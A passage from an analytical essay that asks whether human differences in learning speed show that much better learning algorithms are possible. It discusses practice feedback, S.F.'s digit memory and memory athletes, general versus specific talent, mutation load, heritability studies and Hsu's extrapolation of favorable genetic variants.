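Gobet and Campitelli point out that good players may practice more because they find winning rewarding. A small advantage could then grow. A child who learns slightly faster does better than the others, enjoys the activity more, practices more and gets further ahead.

Suppose Clara gains 1.1 points of skill per hour of practice and David gains 1.0. Both practice for 200 hours in the first year, so Clara finishes with 220 points and David with 200. Encouraged by being ahead, Clara practices 20 percent more each year, while David stays at 200 hours. After ten years:

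Clara's practice: 200 × (1.2¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 5,190 hours

Clara's skill: 5,190 × 1.1 ≈ 5,710 points

David's skill: 2,000 × 1.0 = 2,000 points

Clara is now 2.9 times as skilled as David, although she learns only 10 percent faster. Her schedule of about 20 hours a week in the tenth year is plausible. If they had learned at the same rate and Clara had done better in the first year through luck, she would still have ended up 2.6 times as skilled.

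This feedback also makes it hard to separate the effects of practice and talent. If fast learners choose to practice more, some of the variance that Macnamara's team attributed to practice was caused by differences in learning rate. Researchers who treated hours of practice as unrelated to talent would underestimate the effect of talent.

Counting the hours each person needs to reach a fixed standard removes much of this problem. Clara needs only 9 percent fewer hours than David to reach any given level. Differences in the amount of practice therefore can't explain why some Argentinian players became masters in an eighth of the time others needed. Motivation could still have affected how hard the players concentrated during each hour, which the questionnaire did not measure.

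For a machine, the equivalent of Clara's longer hours would be more data and computing power, which do not count as algorithmic headroom.

### What expertise might mean for machines

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala uses research on experts to ask how far machines could surpass them. Sotala draws on Ericsson and on the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied decision-makers such as firefighters. In this account, experts build mental representations that help them recognize what matters in a situation and predict what is likely to happen next. In unfamiliar situations, they use these representations to simulate possible outcomes.

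Sotala sees room for improvement in both abilities. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, probably because of limited working memory. In a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else. He infers that modest improvements in simulation could greatly improve prediction. However, the best forecasters may also have known more or worked harder, and predicting three times as far ahead does not mean that they learned three times as fast.

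His evidence on learning speed includes a study of children learning musical instruments. Some made far fewer mistakes the second time they played a piece, apparently because they remembered what had gone wrong. Slower learners seemed either not to notice their mistakes or to forget them. A machine could easily record every error. It could also analyze all its experience as carefully as a chess student studies a grandmaster's game, predicting each move and looking for the reason when a prediction is wrong. People can keep up such effort only for short periods.

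Sotala accepts that several of these advantages, such as larger simulations and many parallel lines of thought, may depend on computing power. But he cites research suggesting that people with more working memory may just be better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. If so, at least part of their advantage could come from better software.

Sotala does not estimate how much faster than people a machine could learn. He expects sharply diminishing returns at some point but sees no obvious reason for them to begin at the human level, because the human brain is limited by constraints such as the width of the birth canal and its energy supply, which have nothing to do with the limits of learning. This argument doesn't depend on differences between people. He also suggests that experts' representations are in some sense already optimal, because they use the fewest cues needed for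 a good decision. If so, a better algorithm might reach expert performance on familiar problems sooner without going far beyond it.

Learning also depends on feedback and on having something predictable to learn. Chess masters and weather forecasters become skilled, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often do little better than novices. Poor feedback and unpredictability would hold back a faster learner too. Sotala expects AI to make some of these fields more predictable, as meteorologists did for the weather by replacing guesswork with better theory.

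## Memory experts and people with narrow talents

The clearest example of an ordinary brain that improved greatly through a better method is a student who learned to memorize numbers. Psychologists questioned him about his thoughts throughout two years of practice, so his progress is much better documented than that of chess masters, whom researchers usually meet only after they have become masters.

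### How S.F. learned to remember 80 digits

In the late 1970s, William Chase and Anders Ericsson hired Steve Faloon, a Carnegie Mellon University undergraduate whom they called S.F. in their papers. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson describes him as a typical student there and a serious runner. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was longer after a correct answer and shorter after a mistake. At first he could repeat about seven digits, like most people.

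On the fourth day he told the experimenters that he had reached his limit. On the fifth he began to think of the digits as running times, and his score jumped by four standard deviations. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, report that he reached about 80 digits after more than 250 hours in the laboratory, spread over 25 months. A list of 30 digits shows how his method worked:

1. He decided beforehand how to divide the list: four groups of four digits, three groups of three, and five digits at the end.
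2. While the digits of one group arrived, he held them in mind by their sound and looked for a meaning for the group before.
3. He usually found a running time. The digits 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile.
4. If the digits could not be a time, he used something else. No time has 96 seconds in it, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6 years, and 1943 became a date near the end of the Second World War.
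5. He linked each meaning to a place in a fixed outline, such as the second group in the first cluster.
6. To recall the list, he went through the places in order, retrieved the meaning stored at each one and turned it back into digits. He simply repeated the last five digits to himself until then.

Chase and Ericsson tested whether turning digits into running times helped their subject remember them. When they gave him lists designed to prevent this, his average fell from 15.9 digits to 12.7, even though he still found ways to convert some of the groups. With lists made entirely of running times, his average rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

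The outline mattered at least as much. Another volunteer practiced for about 100 hours and invented equally good meanings, mostly dates and times of day, but never built an outline to keep them in order. She stopped improving at about 18 digits. S.F. ran into similar trouble at that length, because he could not keep more than three or four groups in order, and he got past it by arranging the groups in clusters and later the clusters in larger clusters. A rough division of his gain would therefore be:

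7 to 18 digits, mainly from meanings: a factor of 2.6

18 to 80 digits, mainly from the outline and faster coding: a factor of 4.4

He had worked out nearly all his rules within the first 100 hours. After that he mostly got faster at applying them.

Chase and Ericsson taught S.F.'s system to a second runner, who was slightly ahead of S.F.'s pace after 75 hours. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people with average memories who learned to reproduce 80 to 90 digits using historical dates or concrete objects, though sometimes with up to ten seconds per digit.

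### The same brain with a better method

S.F.'s digit span grew by a factor of 11. Digit span measures competence rather than learning speed, but he also learned faster. After about 200 sessions he could memorize a table of 50 digits in 81 seconds, while three untrained people needed about 10 to 21 minutes. On this one task he learned roughly 8 to 15 times as fast as they did, far more than the factor of about 3 extrapolated for very rare learners in earlier sections.

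This supports the headroom argument in one respect. S.F.'s early limit came from his method, and the same brain could do much more. Anyone who had tested him on the fourth day, including S.F. himself, would have put his limit at about nine digits. By the definition used here, his coding scheme counts as a better learning algorithm for digits, since it changed what his brain stored in response to what he heard.

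But the algorithm worked only for digits. After three months of practice, S.F. could remember about six consonants, no more than anyone else. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory had not grown, because he never kept more than about six digits in it at once. He had learned to use long-term memory instead, by relying on years of knowledge about running. Someone without that or similar knowledge would have had nothing to connect the digits to.

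The memory limit S.F. got around is also specific to people. Even a basic computer can store 80 digits, so a machine would gain nothing from copying his method. His case better supports the general idea that an ordinary learner can hit a limit that has little to do with its hardware. It does not show that the brain's underlying way of learning, which S.F. used to acquire the trick, could be much better.

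### Training novices like memory athletes

A single enthusiastic student could be unusual in ways nobody measured. In 2017, Martin Dresler of Radboud University and his colleagues published a larger study of memory athletes, who compete at memorizing words, numbers and packs of cards. The athletes rely mainly on the method of loci. They imagine walking along a familiar route and placing a vivid image of each item at a landmark, then recall the items by imagining the walk again.

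Dresler's team recruited 23 of the world's top 50 memory athletes and 23 other people of similar age, sex and IQ. *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say* (Goldman, 2017) reports that in one test, 17 of the athletes remembered an average of nearly 71 of 72 words, while people without training remembered about 40.

The team then divided 51 novices into three groups of 17. One group practiced the method of loci for 20 hours, half an hour a day over about 40 days. Another practiced a task that trains working memory, and the third had no training. Discover's *You Can Become a Memory Champion, Too* reports that the loci group went from recalling 26 words to recalling 62. Popular Science gives average gains of 35 words for the loci group, 11 for the working-memory group and 7 for the untrained group. Four months later, without further practice, the loci group did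 almost as well on a new list.

The untrained group probably gained its 7 words because the test was familiar the second time. If the trained group would have gained as much without training, the method raised their recall from about 33 words to 62, a factor of 1.9. That is a large gain for 20 hours of training but much smaller than S.F.'s, though a list of 72 words left no room for a tenfold improvement.

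The short list also understated the gap between the athletes and the novices. The athletes scored almost perfectly, so the test could not measure how much more they might have remembered. Some athletes can memorize 300 random words in 15 minutes without a mistake (Müller, Konrad and colleagues, 2017, *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance*).

Dresler's team also scanned the novices' brains before and after training. They chose 71 areas involved in memory or in visual and spatial thinking, and measured how closely activity in each pair rose and fell together. After training with the method of loci, the novices' patterns looked more like those of the athletes, and the people whose patterns moved furthest in that direction tended to improve most. Neither of the other groups showed this shift. Alzforum's *Mental Training Evokes Superior Memory, Transforms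 Brain Networks* reports that the clearest changes were stronger links from two areas at the front of the brain to areas involved in memory and navigation.

The scans showed no change in the structure of the novices' brains, according to Scientific American's *Don't Forget*. Dresler thought the champions had no general "hardware difference" either. However, Müller and colleagues, including Dresler, looked more closely at the same 23 athletes and found that they had a larger right hippocampus, especially towards the front. The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation. Among the athletes, the size of its rear part was related to world ranking (r = 0.55). Years of training could have enlarged these areas, or people born with larger ones could have been more successful. The claim that better memory requires no difference in brain structure is therefore better supported for the novices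 than for the champions.

Several later results suggest that the method works well but only for memorizing. Ondřej (2025), in *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, pooled studies comparing it with simple repetition and found an average advantage of 0.88 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical user would remember more than about 81 percent of people who just repeated the words. Ondřej rated the quality of the evidence as low or very low, mainly because many of the studies had a high risk of bias. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children practiced a technique for digits for 22 days. Their short-term memory improved, but they gained little on other tests. The memory athletes told Dresler's team that they lose their car keys as often as anyone else. *Cognitive Training*, which combined the results of many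 meta-analyses, found no transfer from any kind of cognitive training to abilities very different from those trained.

### General ability and uneven talents

If trained skills are this narrow, perhaps natural talents are narrow too. A brilliant mathematician might have an ordinary brain that happens to suit mathematics. If so, we would learn little from studying them about how to build a system that learns everything better.

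The strongest evidence against this is g, the factor that different mental tests share. People with high general scores also learned faster in both the Army and the word-pair studies. Memory athletes are a bright group too, even though their skill is very narrow. To match them, Müller and colleagues recruited some of the comparison group from Mensa, the society for people with high IQs.

Most people can name a subject they found easy and another they found hopeless. In his 2015 essay *The Parable Of The Talents*, Scott Alexander recalls winning state-wide prizes for English essays he had hardly worked on, while a "herculean effort" in calculus earned him a C−. Ramanujan lost his place at one college because he would study only mathematics, and left another after failing physiology.

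These observations are compatible with a strong general factor, as a simple model shows. Suppose a person's ability in each field, measured in SDs from the mean, is

ability = 0.7 × g + 0.71 × specific talent

where g and the specific talents are independent and each has an SD of 1. Abilities in any two fields then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is a strong link. But take someone with exactly average g and look at ten fields. The person's best field will typically be about 1.1 SDs above the mean and the worst about 1.1 SDs below it. This average person is better than six people out of seven at one thing and worse than six out of seven at another.

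Under the same model, someone four SDs above the mean in mathematics (about one person in 32,000) has an expected ability of 0.49 × 4 = 1.96 SDs above the mean in any other field. About one person in 40 reaches that level, which is clearly bright but nowhere near genius. About half of the mathematician's advantage comes from g and half from a specific talent.

### Why are talents so specific?

Statistics can describe the specific half without explaining it, and an explanation is surprisingly hard to find. A comparison with artificial neural networks makes the difficulty clearer. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, learns more or less whatever data its developers give it. If it is better at mathematics than at poetry, the reason is usually the examples it saw or the way the developers trained it. The human cortex also looks much the same throughout and seems to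 use one general way of learning, so it is odd that a person can learn programming easily but struggle with mathematics.

Differences that affect the whole brain, such as its size or how well its fibers are insulated, should make people better or worse at everything. They are good candidates for explaining g but can't explain why one person is good at music and another at languages. Damage or a lucky variation in a single brain region would have more specific effects, but regions don't correspond to school subjects. No region is devoted to programming, for example, which is too recent for evolution to have shaped a talent for it. If many small genetic differences are scattered across the brain, their effects should largely average out and leave each region about equally good.

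A more promising idea is that people inherit leanings that make certain kinds of pattern easier to learn. For example, someone might inherit a knack for step-by-step procedures, which would help with programming even if no gene is specific to programming. Nobody has identified the mechanism. It would have to be finer than a brain region but broader than a single type of cell, since changing one type of cell would probably affect the whole brain. Talents could also arise by chance as a brain develops. If so, neural networks that start from different random settings should show different talents after training on the same data. They do not obviously do so, but this is an informal impression that a systematic comparison could prove wrong.

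Selection might partly explain why talents appear uneven, as it may with young and adult champions, because someone who is excellent at one thing can enter a university or profession while being poor at another. But children show uneven talents before anyone has selected them, so selection is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Personality and interest may matter too. A child who likes order may prefer programming to drawing, practice it more and end up far better at it. Much of a person's temperament seems to depend on brain chemicals such as dopamine. These act across much of the brain, so it is unclear how they could favor one school subject over another, but they might only need to create a slight preference, which practice would then enlarge.

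### Which comes first, speed or practice?

If uneven talents result only from uneven practice, they are differences in data and not evidence about learning algorithms. The argument against this is that children notice early how fast they learn compared with their classmates, because starting new topics together gives them frequent and fairly accurate feedback. Early speed then starts the cycle described in the previous section, in which talent and practice reinforce each other.

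Alexander's brother began piano lessons at four, in a class where small children mostly banged on the keys. The teachers soon moved him to Alexander's class, where he became the best student although the others were two or three years older. He went on to win international competitions. As far as Alexander remembers, his brother did not practice much harder than he did until well after people had recognized him as a prodigy. Alexander tried to keep up and found every session a struggle.

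The order of events in this story fits the idea that differences in learning speed came before differences in practice. But most such evidence comes from people's memories of their own childhoods, and Alexander admits that his are hazy. Nobody recorded how many hours the brothers practiced or tested what they knew before their first lesson. As with the students who used tutoring software, children who seem to start with equal skill may already have had different amounts of practice. A better test would measure how fast young children learn several unfamiliar skills, then check years later whether those rates predict what they choose to practice.

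### Combining strengths in one learner

Narrow talent weakens the headroom argument but does not refute it. Suppose the larger estimate from tutoring software is right, and a one-in-32,000 learner improves 2.7 times as fast as average in a particular course. If half of that advantage, on a logarithmic scale, came from general ability, the same person would learn other subjects only √2.7 ≈ 1.6 times as fast as average. The rest of the advantage would come from a brain well suited to that one subject, and engineers could copy it only for that subject.

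The objection would be much stronger if every talent weakened another, because copying a gifted brain would then only redistribute the same capacity. The evidence for g makes this unlikely as a general rule, although there could be trade-offs among the specific talents that remain after allowing for g. London taxi drivers, who memorize the city's streets, show some sign of one. Earlier research on them led Müller and colleagues to check whether growth at the rear of the hippocampus came with shrinkage at the front in memory athletes, and they found no such trade-off. S.F.'s skill with digits didn't visibly weaken his other abilities either, since his memory for consonants remained normal.

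If one strength does not limit another, one learner could in principle have many. People rarely do, partly because the combination is unlikely. If three skills were uncorrelated, only one person in a million would be in the top 1% at all three, though positive correlations make such people less rare. People also have limited time. If each skill took 250 hours, a person practicing 2,000 hours a year could acquire eight skills like S.F.'s annually, but would have time for little else. A machine could run for longer or learn from many copies of itself, but only by using more computing power and data.

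Whether fixed hardware could hold all these strengths depends on whether they are learned or inborn. Learned methods such as S.F.'s outline seem to take up little room, so a learner could store hundreds and choose the right one for each task. Inborn leanings may be harder to combine. If a good musician's brain and a good programmer's brain need different settings throughout, a single network could not have both sets at once, and giving each its own network would take more hardware. Encouragingly, language models do learn programming, law and poetry together, but they get their breadth from enormous amounts of data, so they don't show that one learner could pick up every subject as quickly as the person most talented at it. Even a learner that could do this would only match the best human in each field.

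## Whether exceptional brains are better designed or less damaged

Some people learn faster than others from early childhood, and practice and teaching probably don't account for all of the difference. An inborn advantage would directly support the argument that better learning algorithms are possible if it came from a better way of learning. But a fast learner may instead have the same kind of brain as everyone else, with fewer defects.

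### Rocket cars

Grace illustrated this objection in 2015 with a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank is slow, but it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs. A mechanic could fix it in an afternoon, whereas going from the first primitive car to a rocket car takes roughly two centuries. A visitor who is building a car from scratch, and has not yet matched the slowest car in the yard, would therefore be wrong to infer from the cars' similarity that a vehicle able to do two miles per hour will soon do two hundred.

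Grace adds the more extreme case of a dead person's brain, which closely resembles a living one. AI surpassed dead people long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it was about to overtake living people.

She was arguing against the idea that AI will race through the human range, but her objection also applies to the third step of the headroom argument, that small changes in a brain bring large gains. Mending a small leak in a fuel tank may make a car a hundred times faster, but a mechanic can mend it only once, and the repair doesn't show whether anyone could build a car faster than the best one in the yard.

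On Slate Star Codex, Alexander worried that damage alone leaves too much unexplained. If people differ only because some brains are more damaged than others, it seems odd that computers should take decades to get from an average person's level to Einstein's, when the gap between a mouse and an average person looks so much larger. He suggested a possible explanation using an invented "Zoological IQ", on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20 and Einstein 200. These scores are purely illustrative, since no real scale covers both mice and people. If the human design can reach 200, a brain could lose three-quarters of its ability and still score 50, well above any chimpanzee. In Grace's terms, a very fast car can lose a lot of speed and still outrun a bicycle. Alexander found it shocking that humans might be so far ahead of other animals, but could think of no other explanation for such a wide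 human range.

### How mutation keeps people different

Grace also gave a reason to expect people to differ no matter how hard the human design is to improve. Every child has several dozen mutations that neither parent had. Most do nothing, but some are harmful. People with harmful mutations tend to leave fewer descendants, so natural selection slowly removes these mutations while new ones keep appearing. A person's mutation load is the harmful mutations they carry because selection has not yet removed them.

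For a single gene, the two processes balance when

frequency of damaged copies ≈ u ÷ s

Here u is the chance that a mutation damages a working copy in one generation, and s is the fraction by which one damaged copy reduces a person's number of children. Suppose u is 1 in 100,000 and s is 1 percent. Then one copy in 1,000 is damaged. If 10,000 genes affected the brain in this way, a person, who has two copies of each, would carry an average of

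2 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 20 damaged copies

The number of damaged copies would vary from person to person by chance, with an SD of √20 ≈ 4.5. If every damaged copy did the same harm and nothing else affected ability, someone one SD above average would have 15 or 16, and someone one SD below would have 24 or 25. A person with none would be 4.5 SDs above average.

These numbers are hypothetical, but the formula shows why Grace thinks human differences are weak evidence of how hard improvement is. The spread depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm they do and how quickly selection removes them, so it would be the same whether a better brain was one mutation away or impossible.

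Grace said the argument holds only under two conditions. First, harmful mutations must cause much of the variation in intelligence, which she thought plausible but not established. Second, the harm from a typical mutation must not be closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. If it were, the variation in intelligence would be evidence of how hard that design is.

### Why a genius is unlikely to have new mental machinery

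Yudkowsky reached a similar view of human differences through a different argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He argued that Einstein and von Neumann could not have had much mental machinery that ordinary people lack, because sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes. A combination that works well in one person mostly breaks up in that person's children.

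His example is an ability that needs ten parts. Suppose each part comes from a different gene, half the population has it, and the ability fails if any part is missing. The chance of having all ten is

0.5¹⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,024

So about one person in 1,000 has the ability. Selection would do little to make it more common, because only one in 512 people with any given part also has the other nine. If having all ten parts led people to have 10 percent more children, each part would give an average advantage of about 0.02 percent. But if everyone already had the other nine, the tenth would give the full 10 percent and spread quickly. Complex machinery therefore evolves one part at a time, with each new part building on those that everyone already has, and the whole species ends up with it.

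Complex machinery can still fail in some people. If a mechanism needed ten parts and 99 percent of the population had each one, only 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent would have all ten. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the "same make and model", with minor differences in size and ornament and the occasional missing piece. This fits Grace's picture well, since differences in complex machinery would mostly be faults.

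The argument doesn't exclude simple changes. A single variant (a version of a stretch of DNA that differs from the usual one) might change how much each experience strengthens a synapse, and it could be useful without any other changes. The argument also doesn't exclude lucky combinations of parts that are common for other reasons. If half the population has each part, the chance of having all of fifteen such parts is 0.5¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768, which is about as rare as a score four SDs above the mean.

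Identical twins would share an ability that depended on a rare combination of genetic variants, but ordinary siblings seldom would. The physicist Stephen Hsu's *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) gives IQ correlations of 0.82 for identical twins raised together and 0.77 for those raised apart, though there were only 87 pairs of the latter. The corresponding figures for siblings are 0.47 and 0.38, and the correlation for unrelated children raised in the same adoptive family is 0.05. Siblings share about half of their parents' genetic differences and are roughly half as similar in IQ as identical twins, as expected if many variants each had a small, separate effect. However, these correlations describe ordinary people and would hardly change if one person in 30,000 owed their ability to a rare combination.

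### How much of the variation is genetic?

According to Hsu, two people's DNA differs at about one position in 1,000, or a few million positions in total. Human and chimpanzee DNA differs at about one in 100. Geneticists have tried to find out how much of the variation in intelligence is associated with genetic differences between people, and whether the relevant differences look like damage.

Twin and sibling studies put the heritability of general intelligence at about 0.6 to 0.8. Estimates from DNA are lower. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the complete genomes of 347,630 unrelated people in UK Biobank to check whether those with more similar DNA also had more similar traits. They estimated the heritability of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, at 0.33. A comparison of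 relatives in the same database gave 0.41, and the difference was within the margin of error.

UK Biobank's test of fluid intelligence is the short, noisy one that Nave's team used. Random error in the scores counts as variation that genes can't explain, so dividing by the test's reliability of about 0.6 gives a rough corrected figure:

0.33 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.55

This is just below the twin estimates. But Wainschtein's team also found that the raw estimate was too high because genes and living conditions vary from one part of Britain to another. The geneticist Sasha Gusev discusses this problem in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*. Correcting for ancestry and geography lowered the estimates for fluid intelligence and education from 48 to 61 percent to between 32 and 34 percent, but barely changed the estimate for height. Gusev says nobody knows whether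 these corrections go too far or not far enough. He thinks twin studies overstate heritability by a factor of about two across many traits.

Comparisons within families largely avoid this problem, because chance determines which of a parent's two gene copies a child receives. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) found that common variants accounted for 23 percent of the variance in fluid intelligence in the population and 21 percent within families, but the within-family figure has a standard error of 9 percentage points. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) compared siblings and also found evidence that genes affect test scores directly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* observes that both sides in the heritability debate accept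 Wainschtein's study but disagree about what it shows.

A heritability of a third or more makes inborn differences worth explaining, but it doesn't make intelligence fixed. Turkheimer warns in *Missing Heritability Revisited* against treating heritability as a biological constant. Raw scores on some intelligence tests rose by as much as 30 points over the past century, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Hsu attributes the rise to the end of widespread deprivation, noting that American adults in 1900 averaged about seven years of schooling. On that view, many ordinary brains used to perform far below their potential even though nothing was wrong with their genes.

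### Evidence of damage

The clearest evidence of harmful mutations comes from rare variants that disable a gene. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the protein-coding DNA of more than 450,000 people in UK Biobank and found that people with more rare, damaging variants had less education, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link with g in 76,783 people without schizophrenia.

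Chen's team identified eight individual genes, and van den Berg and colleagues have since identified 26. In all 26, rare variants were associated with lower scores, typically by 0.25 to 1 SD, or about 4 to 15 IQ points. Fourteen of the genes were already known causes of developmental disorders, but the results barely changed when the researchers excluded people with a recorded diagnosis. Apparently healthy adults can therefore carry a variant that lowers their IQ by several points. None of the 26 genes was linked to higher scores, but this is less informative because the researchers looked mainly for variants likely to disrupt a gene, and disrupting a gene at random rarely improves how the brain works.

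Such faults are too rare to explain much of the variation between people. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that rare coding variants account for 1 percent of the variance in adults' cognitive performance. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so differences in this kind of damage typically shift a person's score by 0.1 SD, or 1.5 IQ points. If people carried an average of 20 equally harmful variants, as in the hypothetical example, removing all of them would raise the average score by only √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 SD, or about 7 points.

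Malawsky's team also followed 6,495 British children whose IQ had been measured or estimated at ages 4, 8 and 16. At age 4, gene-disabling variants were associated with IQ 3.9 times as strongly near the bottom of the range (around 75) as near the top (around 125). By 16 this difference had disappeared and the overall association had weakened. In contrast, scores that combine thousands of common variants became more strongly associated with IQ as the children got older, mainly in the upper half of the range. The absence of rare gene-disabling variants may therefore help explain why a child isn't far behind at 4, but it explains much less of why a teenager is far ahead.

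The same study can be used to check the idea that mutation and selection are in balance. Among variants likely to disable important genes, inherited ones explained 3.5 times as much of the variance in IQ as new mutations did, so new mutations accounted for about 22 percent (1 ÷ 4.5) of the variance these variants explained. If mutation and selection are in balance, selection removes as much of this damage each generation as new mutations add, which would be roughly a fifth. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers think they overestimated the contribution of new mutations. Damage of this kind lasts for several generations, as Grace's argument requires, but it contributes only a little to the differences between people.

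Rare variants outside the protein-coding parts of genes add more. Across 34 traits, Wainschtein and colleagues attributed an average of about 22 percent of the heritability they found in DNA to variants with a frequency below 1 percent. The share for education was 43 percent, the highest of any trait. If the share for fluid intelligence lies between those figures, rare variants of all kinds account for about 7 to 14 percent of the variance in scores. Common variants account for most of the rest of the heritability.

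### Are common variants faults?

Common variants are harder to classify. A variant that lowers IQ by a fraction of a point has almost no effect on how many children people have, so it could become common even if it is a minor fault. In that case, mutation load in a broad sense might explain most of the inherited variation after all. Hsu suspects something like this, and estimates that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence and that the less common version usually lowers it.

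Hsu's evidence is that two people who were both below average in ability tended to differ at more positions in their DNA than two people who were both above average. This makes sense if each person's small faults are at different positions, because two people with more faults would then differ at more positions. But Hsu estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in ability went with only about 40 extra differences in DNA, while random noise amounted to 50 to 100 with only a few thousand people.

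A genetic variant that lowers test scores may also be useful for something else. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues, 2017) models variants that each affect many traits, under selection that favors intermediate trait values. In this model, selection on a variant depends on all its effects, so its frequency doesn't necessarily show whether it is good or bad for any particular trait. For example, a variant that raised intelligence might stay rare because it weakened the heart.

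Rare variants often have several effects. In Chen's study, six of the eight genes were also associated with traits other than cognition. Damage to one of them, *KDM5B*, was associated with lower reasoning scores, a weaker grip, bipolar disorder and differences in bone density. A mutation that disables such a gene is clearly a fault. But if a common variant slightly improves one trait and worsens another, neither "damage" nor "better design" really describes it.

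The genetic evidence therefore supports only part of Grace's objection. Harmful mutations do make some people less able, and nobody has found anything resembling a new mental mechanism in the most able people. But clear damage explains only a small share of the differences, and researchers don't know how much of the rest comes from minor faults, trade-offs or harmless alternatives. All these studies also measured test scores rather than how fast people learn.

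### Combining every favorable variant

If thousands of genetic variants each make a small difference, nobody has far more of the favorable ones than average. Hsu argues that a person who had them all would be much more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

The calculation is simple if the variants are independent, have equal effects and have two equally common versions, one of which raises intelligence. With N variants, each person has 2N copies, and each copy is favorable with a probability of one half, like the toss of a coin. So:

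average number of favorable copies = 2N × ½ = N

SD = √(2N × ½ × ½) = √(N ÷ 2)

The best possible genome has 2N favorable copies, or N more than average. Dividing this by the SD gives its distance above the mean:

N ÷ √(N ÷ 2) = √(2N)

With 5,000 variants, the average person has 5,000 favorable copies and the SD is 50. The best genome has 10,000, so it is 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 SDs above average. The chance that random mating would produce it is 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰.

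Hsu applied a rougher version of the formula, √N, to 10,000 variants and also got 100 SDs. In Nautilus he described this as an IQ of more than 1,000. His stronger point is that no one has ever had more than a small part of this potential. He guessed that von Neumann was six SDs above the mean. With 5,000 variants, von Neumann would have needed 300 extra favorable copies, and 4,700 more would still have been available.

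The figure of 100 SDs depends heavily on the simplifying assumptions, even if the variants' effects add together. If the unfavorable version of each variant has frequency p instead of one half, the distance to the best genome is √(2Np ÷ (1 − p)), which is smaller when unfavorable versions are rare, because people already lack most of them. The distance is also smaller if a few variants matter much more than the others. It is measured in SDs of the genetic part of intelligence. Test scores also vary for other reasons, so the distance in SDs of test scores is this figure multiplied by the square root of the heritability.

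| Assumptions for 5,000 variants | Best genome, in SDs above the mean |
|---|---|
| Equal effects, versions equally common, heritability of 1 | 100 |
| Unequal effects (exponential distribution) | 71 |
| Heritability of 0.33 | 57 |
| Unfavorable versions have a frequency of 10% | 33 |
| All three changes together | 13.5 |

In Hsu's own model, unfavorable variants are rare. His example has 10,000 positions, and the average person has the favorable version at 9,000 of them and the unfavorable version at 1,000, with an SD of about 30. A person with no unfavorable versions would be 1,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 33 SDs above average, a third of the figure he gave in Nautilus. The best genome in this model is one without faults, so Hsu's extrapolation and Grace's objection are compatible. A faultless person is 4.5 SDs above the mean if people carry an average of 20 faults, but more than 30 SDs above it if they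 carry 1,000 tiny ones.

### Objections to the extrapolation

The calculation assumes that the effects of genetic variants still add up far outside the range anyone has observed. Hsu gives good reasons to think they add up among ordinary people. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of variants that work only together, and if harmful variants are rare, two that affect each other will seldom occur in the same person. But with 5,000 variants, a person five SDs above the mean has only 250 extra favorable copies. Nearly everyone is therefore at most 5 percent of the way from the average genome to the best one.

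Even a slight decline in returns would make a large difference over that distance. Suppose each additional SD's worth of favorable variants raises intelligence by 5 percent less than the one before. The first five would add 4.5 SDs instead of 5, a shortfall researchers would struggle to detect, particularly because test designers adjust IQ scores to fit a bell curve. But all 100 would add only 20 SDs.

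Height shows how badly such an extrapolation can go wrong. Like intelligence, it varies with thousands of small genetic differences, and Hsu repeatedly compares the two. If men average 1.75 meters with an SD of 7 centimeters, a man 100 SDs above the mean would be 8.75 meters tall, five times the normal height. With the same proportions, he would weigh 125 times as much, but his bones would have only 25 times the cross-sectional area, so each square centimeter of bone would bear five times the normal load. Brains have to fit through a birth canal, stay cool and get enough energy, though they may not have as obvious a limit.

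Side effects would also grow. Suppose variants that raise intelligence also tend slightly to raise some other trait, such as blood pressure, with a genetic correlation of 0.1. Choosing the favorable version at every position would then raise the other trait by about 0.1 × 100 = 10 of its own genetic SDs, which could easily be fatal. Someone designing a genome could leave out the variants with the worst side effects, but the gain in intelligence would then be smaller.

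Environmental influences make it hard to know which variants to choose. A variant may seem to raise intelligence only because it is more common in families with money or in places with good schools. Malawsky and colleagues found that the link between children's genetic scores and their IQ weakened but did not disappear after they accounted for the parents' genes. Anyone who picked variants from such data would include some that have no effect on intelligence.

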